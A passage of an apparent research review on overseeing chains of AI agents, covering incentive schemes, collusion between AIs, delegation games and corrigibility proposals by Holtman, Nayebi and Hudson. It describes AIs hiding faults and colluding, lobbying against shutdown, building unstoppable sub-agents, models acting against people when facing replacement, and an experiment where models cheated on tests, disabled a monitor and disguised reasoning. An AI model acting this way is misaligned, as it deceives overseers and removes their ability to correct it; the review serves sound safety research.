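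A larger penalty would not reduce the number of hidden faults. If AI1 stood to lose 240, the human would recheck only 2.5 per cent of the jobs, and 1 per cent of jobs would still contain a hidden fault. The rate of hidden faults depends only on what a recheck costs the human and what it saves. The human could do better by committing to always recheck 6 per cent of the jobs. AI1 would then never hide a fault, but the rechecks would never find anything and the human would be tempted to stop them.

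Rahman's solution is to give the monitor something to find. The principal secretly tells the worker to shirk now and then, and rewards the monitor for reporting it. A human could similarly plant faults in AI2's output and reward AI1 for catching them. The human knows where these faults are and can grade AI1 without redoing the work. It would be safer not to tell AI2, which might warn AI1. The method also fails if AI1 can tell planted faults from real ones, and it can't cover faults the human can't think of, which is a bigger problem when AI2 is more capable than the human.

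Random checks also let one person supervise a long chain. Mookherjee describes a 1978 model by Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz in which supervisors need supervision themselves. If people know when someone is watching, they work only then. Every hour of work then takes an hour of supervision, which takes another hour from the level above, and the owner ends up supplying as many hours as the workers do. If people don't know when they are being watched, one hour of supervision can keep several of them working. An owner who checks only ten senior supervisors can then keep a thousand workers busy, if each senior supervisor checks ten junior ones and each junior supervisor checks ten workers. If supervising workers directly is profitable enough, the owner's profit keeps growing as the firm adds levels.

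But this model assumes that supervisors report honestly what they see, so random checks deal with laziness but not collusion. In another model that Mookherjee describes, auditors catch collusion when reports from successive levels contradict each other, which becomes less likely as the organisation grows. A human at the top of a long chain of AIs might therefore be able to keep all of them working without finding out what they were doing.

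### Measuring control and cooperation

AIs may also interact with AIs that act for other people. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models several principals who each delegate fully to their own agent. It distinguishes control failures, in which an agent doesn't act as its principal wants, from cooperation failures, in which the agents get poor results together.

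In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car alone on its road scores 6 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. If both cars choose the same road, each scores 3 on the motorway or 0 on the beach road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. If one had taken the beach road, they would have averaged 4. Each car may be doing exactly what its passenger wants, so better control wouldn't help. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly rational, a game's only equilibrium can lose almost all the value the principals could have had.

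They measure control and cooperation with four scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | 1 if identical, 0 if opposite |
| Individual capability | How close an agent's choice comes to its best response, starting from its worst | 0.5 for a car that tosses a coin |
| Collective alignment | How close the agents' preferences are to maximising their total welfare | 1 if all want the same thing |
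| Collective capability | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best achievable average the agents close | 0.5 for two fully rational cars that average 3.5 |

To compare preferences, Sourbut and colleagues first rescale the payoffs, since doubling all of an agent's payoffs doesn't change what it would choose. Individual alignment is then 1 minus half the distance between the agent's rescaled payoffs and its principal's. In the version they use for their experiments, this equals 1 − ½√(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of payoffs. Uncorrelated preferences therefore score about 0.29 rather than 0.5.

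The main theorem limits how far the principals can fall short of the best average they could achieve. The limit is the sum of a term for misalignment between principals and agents, a term for the agents' lack of capability, and a remainder that depends on how the agents weigh the different principals' interests. A separate result concerns conflict between players, which can keep even the best achievable average below what everyone would get if all had their first choice. In the example of the two cars, the best achievable average is 4, and everyone would get 6 if all had their first choice.

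The remainder matters even when all the agents are loyal. Suppose one option gives two principals 5 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 8. Each agent has the same preferences as its principal, but the first agent's payoffs are twice its principal's. If the agents cooperate perfectly to maximise their own total, they choose the first option, which gives them 10 rather than 8. The principals then get 5 in total instead of 8. This loss is possible because the two agents want different things. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly loyal and capable agents guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. If the agents also all wanted the same thing, there would be no remainder, and the principals would get the best total available. This fits the researchers' conclusion that good outcomes generally require success on all four measures, and that such success is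 enough.

Sourbut and colleagues varied one score at a time, holding the others at 0.9, and generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each at every step. The principals' welfare rose as each score increased. The researchers judge alignment more important than capability in these games because agents can easily coordinate in small games. Collective alignment limited the principals' welfare even when conditions were otherwise ideal. The researchers could also estimate alignment from limited data much more easily than capability, because an agent's choices may never show the better or worse results it could have reached.

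These games do not cover AI2, which has two principals, one of them an AI that also acts. But the weighting problem applies directly to AI2. It might understand exactly what the human and AI1 each want and still fail the human by giving AI1's wishes too much weight.

### Contracts that an AI can learn

The examples so far assume that whoever sets the bonus knows the odds. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), the principal learns what to offer. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. Like the gold miner's employer, the principal sees only outcomes, so before the agent acts, it offers a payment of zero or more for each possible outcome.

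In one of their examples, the agent can go left or right, but the outcome matches its choice nine times in ten. Going left costs the agent 0.8, and going right costs nothing. The principal gets about 1.56 from a left outcome and nothing from a right one. If the principal pays *b* for a left outcome, the agent goes left when 0.9*b* − 0.8 is at least 0.1*b*, so *b* must be at least 1. If this decision is considered on its own, paying 1 leaves the principal with 0.5 on average, compared with about 0.16 if it pays nothing.

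A longer task has such a choice at every step, and the outcome of one step determines the situation at the next. Ivanov and colleagues alternate between finding the agent's best response to the current contracts and finding the principal's best contracts given that response. They prove that for a task with *T* steps, this process takes at most *T* + 1 rounds to reach an equilibrium in which neither side would want to change its plan at any point. The last step settles first because no steps come after it, and the earlier ones then settle in reverse order, as in backward induction.

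For larger tasks, neural networks estimate the values, so small errors are unavoidable. At a payment of exactly 1, the agent in the example is indifferent between left and right, so a tiny error could make it choose the wrong one. Ivanov and colleagues analyse slightly higher payments as a safeguard, though the method came close to equilibrium without the higher payments in their experiments with random decision trees.

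They also tested contracts in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect coins on a seven-by-seven grid. Coins of an agent's own colour are worth five times as much to it as the other's, so both do better if each leaves the other's coins alone. An outside principal learned to pay for cooperation while spending as little as possible. A simpler hand-designed payment rule with the same total subsidy produced significantly less welfare.

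During training, the principal had access to the agent's optimisation problem. The researchers then tested the principal's contracts on agents it could not look inside. In the real world, AI1 might have no such training period, or might practise on a version of AI2 that behaves differently from the one it later employs.

### Making subordinates compete

A principal who can't pay can still choose whose work to accept. Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin use the example of a grant agency in *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (2023). Each researcher has several possible proposals, values them differently than the agency does, and gains only if the agency picks the one they submit.

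Suppose a researcher has one proposal worth 9 to the agency and 2 to herself, and another worth 6 to the agency and 5 to herself. If she is the only applicant, she submits the second. If she knows a rival could submit one worth 7 to the agency, she has to submit the first to win. The best agent has to beat the best offer its closest rival could make, so the principal loses at most the difference between the two agents' best offers.

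Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that if the agents are equally skilled, the principal's average loss is at most half of the possible range with two agents, and at most about 37 per cent of it with very many. These figures assume that the agents know one another's options. If one agent is far better than the rest, competition barely restrains it, and the principal can lose almost the whole range. A human therefore can't discipline one very capable AI2 by having it compete with several weak ones.

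*ALIGN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Three models act as agents, and each generates a set of answers to a maths problem and submits one. A fourth model, the principal, ranks the submissions. An algorithm then makes each agent more likely to submit answers that it generates often and that the principal ranks highly. The process runs for up to 20 rounds.

Zhu and colleagues prove that competition can give the principal an answer at least as good, in equilibrium, as it would get from a single agent with the same total number of candidate answers. They describe this elsewhere as a strict improvement, but the theorem shows only that the principal does no worse. It requires three conditions:

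- An agent never submits an answer if it has another that is at least as good for both itself and the principal and better for one of them.
- All agents generate the same number of answers, of similar quality.
- The agents' preferences don't tend to run against the principal's.

The first condition held for about nine problems in ten, but the third held less often. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the agents' preferences correlated positively with the principal's on only 66 to 73 per cent of the problems.

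ALIGN's gains were also small. On the harder MATH problems, it got 34.8 per cent right, compared with 33.0 per cent for the best alternative. On GSM8K it got 64.3 per cent, compared with 62.8 per cent for a majority vote among one model's answers. All the models were small and open, and current systems do far better on such problems. The experiments suggest that competition helps a little when subordinates broadly agree with their principal, but they didn't include subordinates with different goals.

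### What a model can gain or lose

These theories apply only if there is something AI2 wants or wants to avoid. For Ivanov and colleagues' agents, a payment is a number added to the reward they are trained to maximise, so payments work by design. A deployed language model usually no longer learns from rewards, so promising it points in its instructions affects its behaviour only if earlier training has made it respond to such promises.

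In ALIGN, the language models generate their answers before the competition starts, and a separate algorithm then changes how likely each answer is to be submitted. The models learn nothing from winning or losing, so ALIGN doesn't show that language models respond to incentives. The result is still useful because a principal can get better answers by selecting among them, even if its subordinates have no preferences.

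A developer can penalise a model by retraining or replacing it, and AI1 can stop AI2 or discard its work. But a penalty meant to keep AI2 honest could give it a reason to deceive. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models that learned they were about to be replaced acted against the people they worked for. By their account, this behaviour disappears only when the model faces no threat and its goals do not conflict with its task.

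AIs can collude without anything like a bribe. AI1 is responsible for AI2's work, so AI1 protects them both by hiding a fault in it. In return, AI2 could avoid mentioning that AI1's instructions were unclear.

### When both are copies of one model

Copies of one model may not need favours to collude. In the earlier example, the human had to pay AI1 more than 6 because only 60 per cent of what AI2 gave up reached it. If AI1 and AI2 share a goal and count each other's gains and losses as their own, AI1 treats AI2's penalty of 10 as its own loss and reports the fault only for more than 10. Any bounty large enough to make AI1 report then also gives the pair a reason to produce faults, because the bounty exceeds the penalty.

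In general, if a share *e* of any favour gets through, the bounty must lie between 10*e* and 10/*e*, provided that AI1 can't cause faults on its own. The range is 6 to about 16.7 at 60 per cent and 9 to about 11.1 at 90 per cent, and it disappears at 100 per cent. The human can widen the range by making favours harder to exchange, for example by keeping the two AIs from communicating privately, but this doesn't address a goal that they already share.

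Running on the same model doesn't prove two AIs share a goal in this sense. A copy whose goal is its own success may readily expose another copy's mistake. Hao and Ho found that a short course of training can change what a model identifies with, which suggests that loyalty between copies isn't fixed. The weak self-preference reported from Anthropic's grading tests is also mildly reassuring, though the models had nothing at stake in the grades.

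Even honest copies tend to make the same mistakes. If AI2 overlooks a fault because of a gap in its training, AI1 has the same gap and may overlook it too. Three subordinates that are each wrong 30 per cent of the time will all be wrong on 2.7 per cent of problems if their errors are independent, but on 30 per cent if they always err together.

Copies do suit one part of the theory, because competition works best between equals. Zhu and colleagues ran ALIGN with three copies of a Mistral model that differed only in how randomly they chose their words. It solved 34.4 per cent of the MATH problems, almost as many as with three different models. A Qwen model acted as the principal and ranked the copies' answers. A human could likewise have several AI2s of one kind compete and another kind of model judge them, though models trained on similar text may still share some blind spots.

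## Making agents pass corrigibility on to the agents they create

Payments and inspections can improve AI2's work, but people may also need to stop AI2 or change its goal. A corrigible AI has no incentive to resist when they do this to it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term and listed what it requires of an AI with a shutdown button. The AI should

- shut down when someone presses the button;
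- have no incentive to stop people from pressing it;
- have no incentive to press it or get someone else to press it;
- have an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only in so far as they also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues found no design that clearly met every requirement and left the problem "wide-open".

The requirement that an AI pass corrigibility on to its sub-agents and successors doesn't follow from the others, which concern only the AI's own shutdown button. Suppose AI1 makes paperclips and has built AI2 to run a second factory. Someone presses AI1's button and AI1 stops at once, but AI2 carries on because it has no button. AI1 may have left the button out because building one takes resources, and because a helper that people might stop or alter is less useful for AI1's goal than one they can't. Some methods of making AI1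 indifferent to its own shutdown also make it ignore whatever happens afterwards, including what AI2 does.

### The off-switch game

Many later models build on *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that is designed to satisfy a human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

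Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average if the human knows which case it is and decides correctly, because the human allows the good action and prevents the bad one. The robot therefore waits for the human's decision and does not disable its off switch.

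This depends on how well the human decides. If the human is wrong 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 2, the same as acting. A robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good loses its reason to wait once the human is wrong 5 per cent of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) summarises a similar result from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that a robot has less incentive to allow shutdown if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational.

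The original game has no created agents, but one can add a helper that carries out the action. A helper that the human can stop is worth 6 to the robot and an unstoppable one is worth 2, so the robot would build the stoppable one. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes a broader claim of this kind from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, while criticising his wider view. Christiano argues that a corrigible agent would prefer to build agents that share its overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't yet share them perfectly itself. Both arguments assume an AI that already tries to serve people, since one that just wants paperclips has no such reason to make its helper stoppable. Nobody knows how to reliably build an AI that tries to serve people.

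### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tries to add corrigibility to an AI that has some other goal. The example is a simulated AI that runs a car factory and can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones in each time step. An electric car always brings a reward of 1. A petrol car brings 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. Without interference, people press the button at the end of the sixth step, but the AI can build one car fewer and use the resources to lobby for a delay.

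An AI that simply maximises its reward obeys the button but lobbies people to delay pressing it. Holtman removes this incentive by compensating the AI when people press the button. The compensation is the difference between the reward it would have received if they had never pressed it and the reward it can get now. Suppose ten steps remain and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If petrol cars would have brought a total reward of 200 over those steps and electric cars will bring 100, the AI receives 100 in compensation. Its total is 200 whether or not people press the button, so it gains nothing from lobbying and would end up with one fewer car.

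As a side effect of the compensation, the AI plans as if nobody will ever press the button. In one simulation, it interrupts production in the sixth step to improve its petrol line, but people press the button at the end of that step, so it never uses the improvement.

Holtman lets the AI add a second production line for petrol cars, run by a sub-agent. One kind of sub-agent stops when the main AI sends it a signal, while the other keeps building petrol cars whatever happens. Both kinds take the same resources to build.

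| Version of the main AI | Lobbies for a delay | Sub-agent it builds |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Yes | Stoppable |
| Full compensation | No | Either kind |
| 90 per cent of the compensation | A little | Stoppable |
| Full compensation and a penalty for a bad outcome after the button press | No | Stoppable |

The AI that lobbies against the button builds the safer sub-agent because it expects people to press the button eventually, and it would then lose 20 in every step if the line were unstoppable. The AI with full compensation doesn't lobby, but it ignores this loss, so it is indifferent between the two sub-agents.

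Holtman's remedy is to penalize the AI by 10,000 whenever it could not earn a minimum reward after a button press. An unstoppable petrol line would lose 20 per step while the main line earned at most 10 from electric cars, so building the petrol line would trigger the penalty. The AI then builds the stoppable sub-agent and still has no reason to lobby.

However, the penalty works only if the reward after the button press counts what the sub-agent makes. Suppose the sub-agent builds petrol engines instead of whole cars. The reward counts only finished cars, so the AI loses no reward by creating a sub-agent that can't be stopped, and none of the versions in the table has an incentive to make it stoppable.

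Holtman suggests some ways to close this gap. Society could make sure the cheapest components for building sub-agents come with stop functions. Designers could penalise the AI for every sub-agent it has created and can't stop, but they would have to define "sub-agent" and "stop" without leaving loopholes. In one of Holtman's examples, the AI subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines for its cars. After the button press, the AI should probably end the subsidy, but it's less clear whether it should disband the club or prevent the members from starting another with their own money.

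Holtman relies on an incentive that advanced AIs would probably have anyway. An AI that is unsure what it will need later would rather have sub-agents it can stop and redirect. Holtman says the design meets all the requirements of Soares and colleagues, but for created agents this depends on the expectation that AIs will have this incentive, not on the proof. The same incentive also gives the AI a reason to keep that control for itself. In the factory, the button reaches only the main AI, which then has to signal the sub-agent. If people cut the main AI's power before it sent the signal, the second line would keep running.

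The design handles successors better, because an AI that judges the future by its present reward function normally avoids creating a successor with a materially different one. But an outsider can bribe it to create one. In Holtman's simulations, a visitor offers the AI free petrol cars if it creates a successor without the compensation rule. The AI refuses four cars but accepts six, and the successor starts lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the necessary bribe to 5,006 cars. With such a large penalty, though, the AI might devote huge resources to protecting its reward function from meteorites, or hand over cars to anyone who threatened to alter it, even if the threat wasn't very credible.

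### Nayebi's spawned agents

Holtman's approach relies on the AI having an incentive to build stoppable sub-agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead makes passing on corrigibility part of how the AI creates agents. It uses a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the AI may each see only part of the situation. The AI's utility is a weighted sum of five parts, with each safety part weighted heavily enough to outweigh the task.

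| Part of the utility | What earns the higher score | Scores in this example | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for the human's approval | 1 or −1 | 43 |
| Switch access | Keeping the off-switch working | Between −1 and 0 | 23 |
| Truthfulness | Making only true statements | 1 or −1 | 22 |
| Low impact | Keeping other options open | 0 or −1 | 21 |
| Task | Doing the job well | Between −10 and 10 | 1 |

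If the AI acts without approval, its deference score falls from 1 to −1, which reduces its utility by 86. It could gain at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 on truthfulness, impact and the task combined, so it always waits for approval, even when the task is as valuable as its limits allow.

Nayebi then extends the game to many rounds and adds a "spawn" action, with which the AI starts a new agent. A meter that runs from 0 to 1 tracks how much control the human has lost. Designers assign each action a risk, and riskier actions push the meter up faster. An AI is corrigible in this game if it meets three conditions, and otherwise pursues its task:

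- **C1:** It shuts down whenever it or the human chooses shutdown.
- **C2:** It never disables, hides or presses the off-switch, and never makes the expected loss of control greater than it would be if the AI did nothing.
- **C3:** Every sub-agent it spawns meets C1, C2 and C3 in all later rounds.

C3 applies to itself, so it covers the sub-agents of sub-agents and any agents they create in turn.

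Nayebi's main theorem for this game bounds the probability that an AI will ever act without approval, lie or do something irreversible, provided it has learned the five parts of its utility almost correctly and plans almost optimally. But the theorem assumes inheritance, because Nayebi defines the spawn action to give each new agent the same five-part utility as its creator. C3 therefore holds by definition. Engineers would have to enforce this inheritance by hard-wiring the five parts and making sure that every spawned agent gets an exact copy. The theorem doesn't show that an AI able to create agents in some other way would choose to pass its utility on.

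The theorem's other assumptions are demanding. Its proof requires the benefit of behaving safely now to exceed everything the AI could gain in later rounds. The discount factor, which is the weight the AI gives to a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now, determines how much those rounds matter. Larger safety weights can satisfy all the proof's conditions only if the discount factor is below about a third. Holtman's simulations use 0.9, at which later rewards can add up to nine times the largest possible reward in the current round. For such cases, Nayebi suggests capping the size of rewards, known as clipping. Clipping all rounds to the same range would not be enough, because it would reduce the benefit of behaving safely now by as much as the later gains.

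Even with a low discount factor, the limit on failures weakens quickly over successive rounds. At a factor of 0.3, ten rounds multiply the effect of the errors by about 73,000, so unless the errors are tiny, the calculated limit exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. The risk also grows with the number of agents. If each of 50 agents has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one will fail is roughly 40 per cent.

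Delegation would also save little work, because an AI that optimises this utility always waits for approval and its sub-agents inherit the same rule. The human's limits would still apply, but the human would have to approve every action of every agent in the chain.

Nayebi acknowledges that attackers could overwrite a spawned agent's values. No program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions for corrigibility. People would therefore need to limit their checks to a fixed period or accept some uncertainty.

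### Hudson's right to refuse

Nayebi splits the utility into parts partly because of an impossibility result. If an AI maximises a single stream of rewards over time, no reward function can meet all the requirements of Soares and colleagues in every environment where the AI can tamper with its rewards. The result assumes that the AI cares about future rewards. Rubi Hudson's approach avoids this assumption by making the AI care only about the reward for its current action.

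Hudson (2025) described a way to transform an AI's goal so that the AI and any agents it creates accept updates. An update here means any change of goal that people request through a designated channel, including shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives a revised account.

The basic transformation is easiest to follow in a small grid. An AI has to reach a target, and its direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off the route disables such requests. If designers punish the AI for refusing requests, it presses the button first. If they reward it for accepting requests, it may linger to try to trigger one.

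Hudson instead gives the AI the right to refuse any update without penalty. Pressing the button then wastes time, because the AI can reach the target just as safely by taking the direct route and refusing. The AI's reward for each action is the long-run value the action would have under its original goal *if it refused updates*. It receives this amount whether it refuses or accepts, so it loses nothing by accepting. A small bonus for accepting then makes it prefer to accept.

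Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the AI refuses updates and 2 if it accepts them, since it will probably have to shut down on the way. The detour to the button is worth 9 in both cases. With a bonus of 1, the rewards become:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept updates | 2 | 11 |
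| Button first, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Button first, accept updates | 9 | 10 |

The AI now takes the direct route and accepts updates. The bonus can be small because it only has to break a tie. But if the AI could press the button without a detour, it would be indifferent to pressing it. Designers must therefore make sure that blocking an update always puts the AI at some disadvantage. Holtman's factory needs the same precaution.

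The AI also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so tampering with its goal or how its reward is calculated comes too late to raise the reward for that choice.

### Extending the right to created agents

A corrigible helper is a disadvantage to its creator because people might change the helper's goal. Hudson deals with this by letting the creator refuse updates to itself and to every agent that descends from it. The creator's reward is again calculated as if it had refused every update, so it has no reason to avoid building a helper just because people can correct that helper.

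This still leaves cases in which an incorrigible helper is better for the original goal, perhaps because it needs no shutdown mechanism. Hudson therefore adds a penalty for actions that create agents which are not recursively corrigible, meaning agents that resist correction or would create others that do. The full reward for an action is

value if updates are refused − *P* (if it creates a forbidden agent) + *b* (if the AI accepts updates),

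where *P* is the penalty and *b* is the bonus. The penalty has to exceed the spread, which is the difference between the highest and lowest values that any action can have.

Suppose AI1 can act alone, build a corrigible helper, or build an incorrigible one. The spread is 10 − 4 = 6, so a penalty of 7 is enough. The last column adds a bonus of 1.

| AI1's choice | Original value | After the penalty | If AI1 accepts updates |
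|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Build a corrigible helper | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Build an incorrigible helper | 10 | 3 | 4 |

AI1 builds the corrigible helper. A penalty of 2 would also produce this choice. But if AI1 didn't know how to build a corrigible helper, a penalty of 2 would lead it to build the incorrigible one, which would be worth 8 after the penalty, compared with 4 for acting alone. With a penalty of 7, AI1 would act alone in that case.

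Without the right to refuse updates to its helper, AI1 might value a corrigible helper at only 3 if people were likely to change the helper's goal. A large enough penalty would still stop AI1 from building an incorrigible helper, but AI1 would then work alone, and people would lose a useful helper that they could correct.

Calculating rewards this way has the same side effect as Holtman's compensation. AI1 values the helper at 9 even if people will almost certainly change the helper's goal the next day. It may therefore put resources into a helper that will do little for the original goal, just as the factory AI improves a petrol line that it will never use.

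Hudson proves that the transformed goal is recursively corrigible and describes it as having no performance penalty as long as nobody requests an update. But the theorem measures value under the transformed goal, which already includes the penalty for forbidden creations. Under that goal, the corrigible helper is the best option at 9, so AI1 loses nothing by choosing it. Under the original goal, AI1 gives up 1 by choosing the helper, and it would give up 6 by acting alone if it couldn't build a corrigible one. People may well accept this loss in exchange for control, but a developer racing less careful rivals might not.

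The earlier example with alternating choices showed why a creator might want a way to bind its creation. Hudson's penalty goes further because AI1 must avoid creating incorrigible agents even when they would serve it better. If AI2 is recursively corrigible, it has no incentive to create an incorrigible AI3 either, and the same applies to each later agent in the chain.

### Which creations to forbid

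The proof assumes a known set of actions that create agents which are not recursively corrigible. Hudson leaves a full definition of this set to later work and suggests a near-term approximation, forbidding the training of a neural network on an incorrigible goal. But many of today's sub-agents are created without training. AI1 could create AI2 by instructing an existing model to ignore requests to stop, which the approximation would not forbid. AI1 might also pay a contractor to train AI2, or publish a design for someone else to build. Defining the set of actions therefore raises a version of Holtman's problem of defining "sub-agent".

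It is also hard to decide whether an action with an uncertain result belongs on the list. Suppose AI1 trains AI2 on a corrigible goal, but 10 per cent of the time AI2 learns to resist correction because of goal misgeneralisation. If training AI2 isn't on the list, AI1 can ignore this risk. If it is, AI1 won't build even a fairly reliable helper. Designers could scale the penalty to the risk, which would reduce the helper's value from 9 to 8.3 in the example. AI1 would still build it, and one helper in ten would be incorrigible. A much larger penalty would make AI1 more careful, but then the result would depend on how well AI1 estimated the risk.

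Hudson's penalty avoids one problem with Holtman's large penalty. It applies only to what AI1 does, so a blackmailer can't trigger it by threatening to build an incorrigible agent. For the same reason, it gives AI1 no incentive to stop others from building one.

The definition also does not specify who should control the designated channel for AI2. If AI1 controls it, AI2 can be perfectly corrigible even though the human has no direct way to stop AI2. Hudson warns that corrigibility can serve narrow private interests and that people must choose carefully which channels to designate and who may use them. In a delegation chain, they would have to make these choices for every generation of agents.

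### Experiments with one agent

Hudson tested the basic transformation in two grid environments. The first has two tiles that each have a 90 per cent chance of shutting the AI down, and each tile can be disabled with its own button. Only one tile counts as a designated channel. The AI should disable the other tile if it is active, but leave the designated one alone and accept shutdown from it. Hudson trained each version of the AI 64 times from different random starting points.

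In the two settings where the designated tile was active, the AI with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of tests. This is close to the maximum, because the tile sends a request only 90 per cent of the time. Every other version accepted shutdown in fewer than 10 per cent of tests. As Hudson's argument predicts, removing the AI's ability to refuse led it to resist in another way. That version learned to press the button that disabled the designated tile, and did so in about 63 per cent of tests in one setting and 80 per cent in the other.

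In the second environment, the AI earns a reward for picking any fruit. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it usually receives an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. The standard version accepted an update about 5 per cent of the time and the transformed version 95 to 98 per cent. A version given a large reward for accepting updates accepted them 96 per cent of the time when fruit was plentiful, but only 74 per cent when it was scarce. The version that could not refuse updates learned to avoid picking unripe fruit under supervision. Where fruit was plentiful, it picked an average of 0.33 such fruit, compared with 7.8 for the standard version.

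The third experiment used three language models: Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Hudson gave them 64 programming problems that they could solve only by cheating on the tests, and told them to cheat. A monitoring model read their reasoning, and Hudson warned them that their code would not run if the monitor detected an intention to cheat. In some versions, the models could switch the monitor off.

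| Average over the three models | No option to disable the monitor | Option to disable it | Option to disable it, with the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated successfully | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. When they could disable the monitor and had the ordinary goal, GLM-5-Turbo disabled it every time and GPT-OSS-120B about a third of the time. Most attempts to disguise reasoning came from Kimi-K2.5, and they didn't work, since the monitor caught almost all the cheating.

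The fall from 73 to 1 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems. Hudson put the transformed goal in the models' instructions instead of training them on transformed rewards. According to the paper's appendix, he told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but "without actually disabling the monitor". In the ordinary instructions, he told them to pass the tests without getting caught. The experiment therefore largely shows that the models obeyed an explicit instruction to leave the monitor on. The fall in disguised reasoning is more informative because the instructions didn't directly forbid it. Even so, a model told to think as though it would disable the monitor had little reason to hide its thoughts.

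Hudson says that applying the transformation during training would probably teach the behaviour more robustly, but leaves this to further experiments. It is uncertain whether current models pursue goals in the sense the theorems require. Replying to a reader of *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, a less formal account of the method, Hudson argues that the transformed rewards would consistently reinforce corrigible behaviour whether or not models pursue such goals.

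The recursive version has a proof, but none of the experiments, including those in the appendices, tests it by letting an AI create another agent. The fruit environment would be a simple place to start. Researchers could let the AI build a second picker and see whether it chooses one that people can update or a slightly more productive one that they can't. They could then let the AI get the more productive picker in a way that isn't on the list of forbidden actions, such as trading fruit for one that already exists.

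## How a weaker creator can check a stronger creation

Hudson's penalty works only if someone can tell whether a helper is corrigible before AI1 builds it. If the helper, AI2, will be more capable than AI1, AI1 can't determine this by predicting everything AI2 will do. Before switching AI2 on, AI1 could instead try to prove something about how AI2 chooses its actions. Or it could switch AI2 on and supervise its work.

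### Trusting a reasoner without predicting its moves

The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they had good reason to expect strong ones because they knew how the program searched possible continuations and what it was searching for. The online entry *Vingean reflection* uses this example to illustrate reasoning about an intelligent system without knowing its exact outputs. The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares, applies the idea to an AI that must reason reliably about its own future versions, even if they are far more intelligent than it is.

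Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff put the problem into mathematical form in 2013. The announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes tiling agents as agents that approve the construction of others very similar to themselves, including in their goals. The design then repeats across generations, like tiles across a floor. This is close to the inheritance condition for stable delegation, but tiling preserves bad goals as reliably as good ones, so a tiling AI with the goal of making paperclips would keep producing successors with that goal.

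### Where the proof breaks down

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof, in a fixed formal system, that it is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and follows the suggestion only if the proof is valid. The component doesn't have to be honest, and because checking a proof usually takes far less skill than finding one, the checker can be much weaker than the component it checks.

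Suppose the suggestion is to create AI2, which has the same design and the same proof system as AI1, and a default action that is good enough for AI1. To approve AI2, AI1 would like to argue as follows:

1. AI2's code shows that it will either take its default action or take another action that comes with a proof.
2. If AI2 takes its default action, the result is good enough.
3. If AI2 takes another action, the proof system contains a proof that this action is at least as good as the default.
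4. Whatever the proof system proves is true, so the action really is at least as good.

The argument fails at step 4. AI2 hasn't found its proofs yet, so AI1 can't check them one by one. Instead, AI1 has to prove, within the same system, that everything the system proves is true. Löb's theorem, which helped the two DupocBots cooperate, makes this impossible, because a system can prove "if this statement is provable here, then it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. AI1 would therefore need to be able to prove that every action open to AI2, however terrible, is at least as good as the default. No sensible default is that bad, so AI1 can't approve AI2 by this argument. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

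If AI1's designers added the assurance as an axiom, AI1's system would become inconsistent. For the false statement 0 = 1, the assurance amounts to the claim that the system contains no contradiction, and Gödel showed that a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so AI1 could approve any successor.

### A task that everyone passes on

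The Löbian obstacle also prevents a mistake. Suppose AI1 wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. If AI1 could assume that everything its successors prove is true, it could reason that AI2 will either press the button or find a proof that a later agent will. Someone presses the button in both cases, so AI1 doesn't need to. AI2 and every later agent can reason the same way about their own successors, so nobody ever presses the button.

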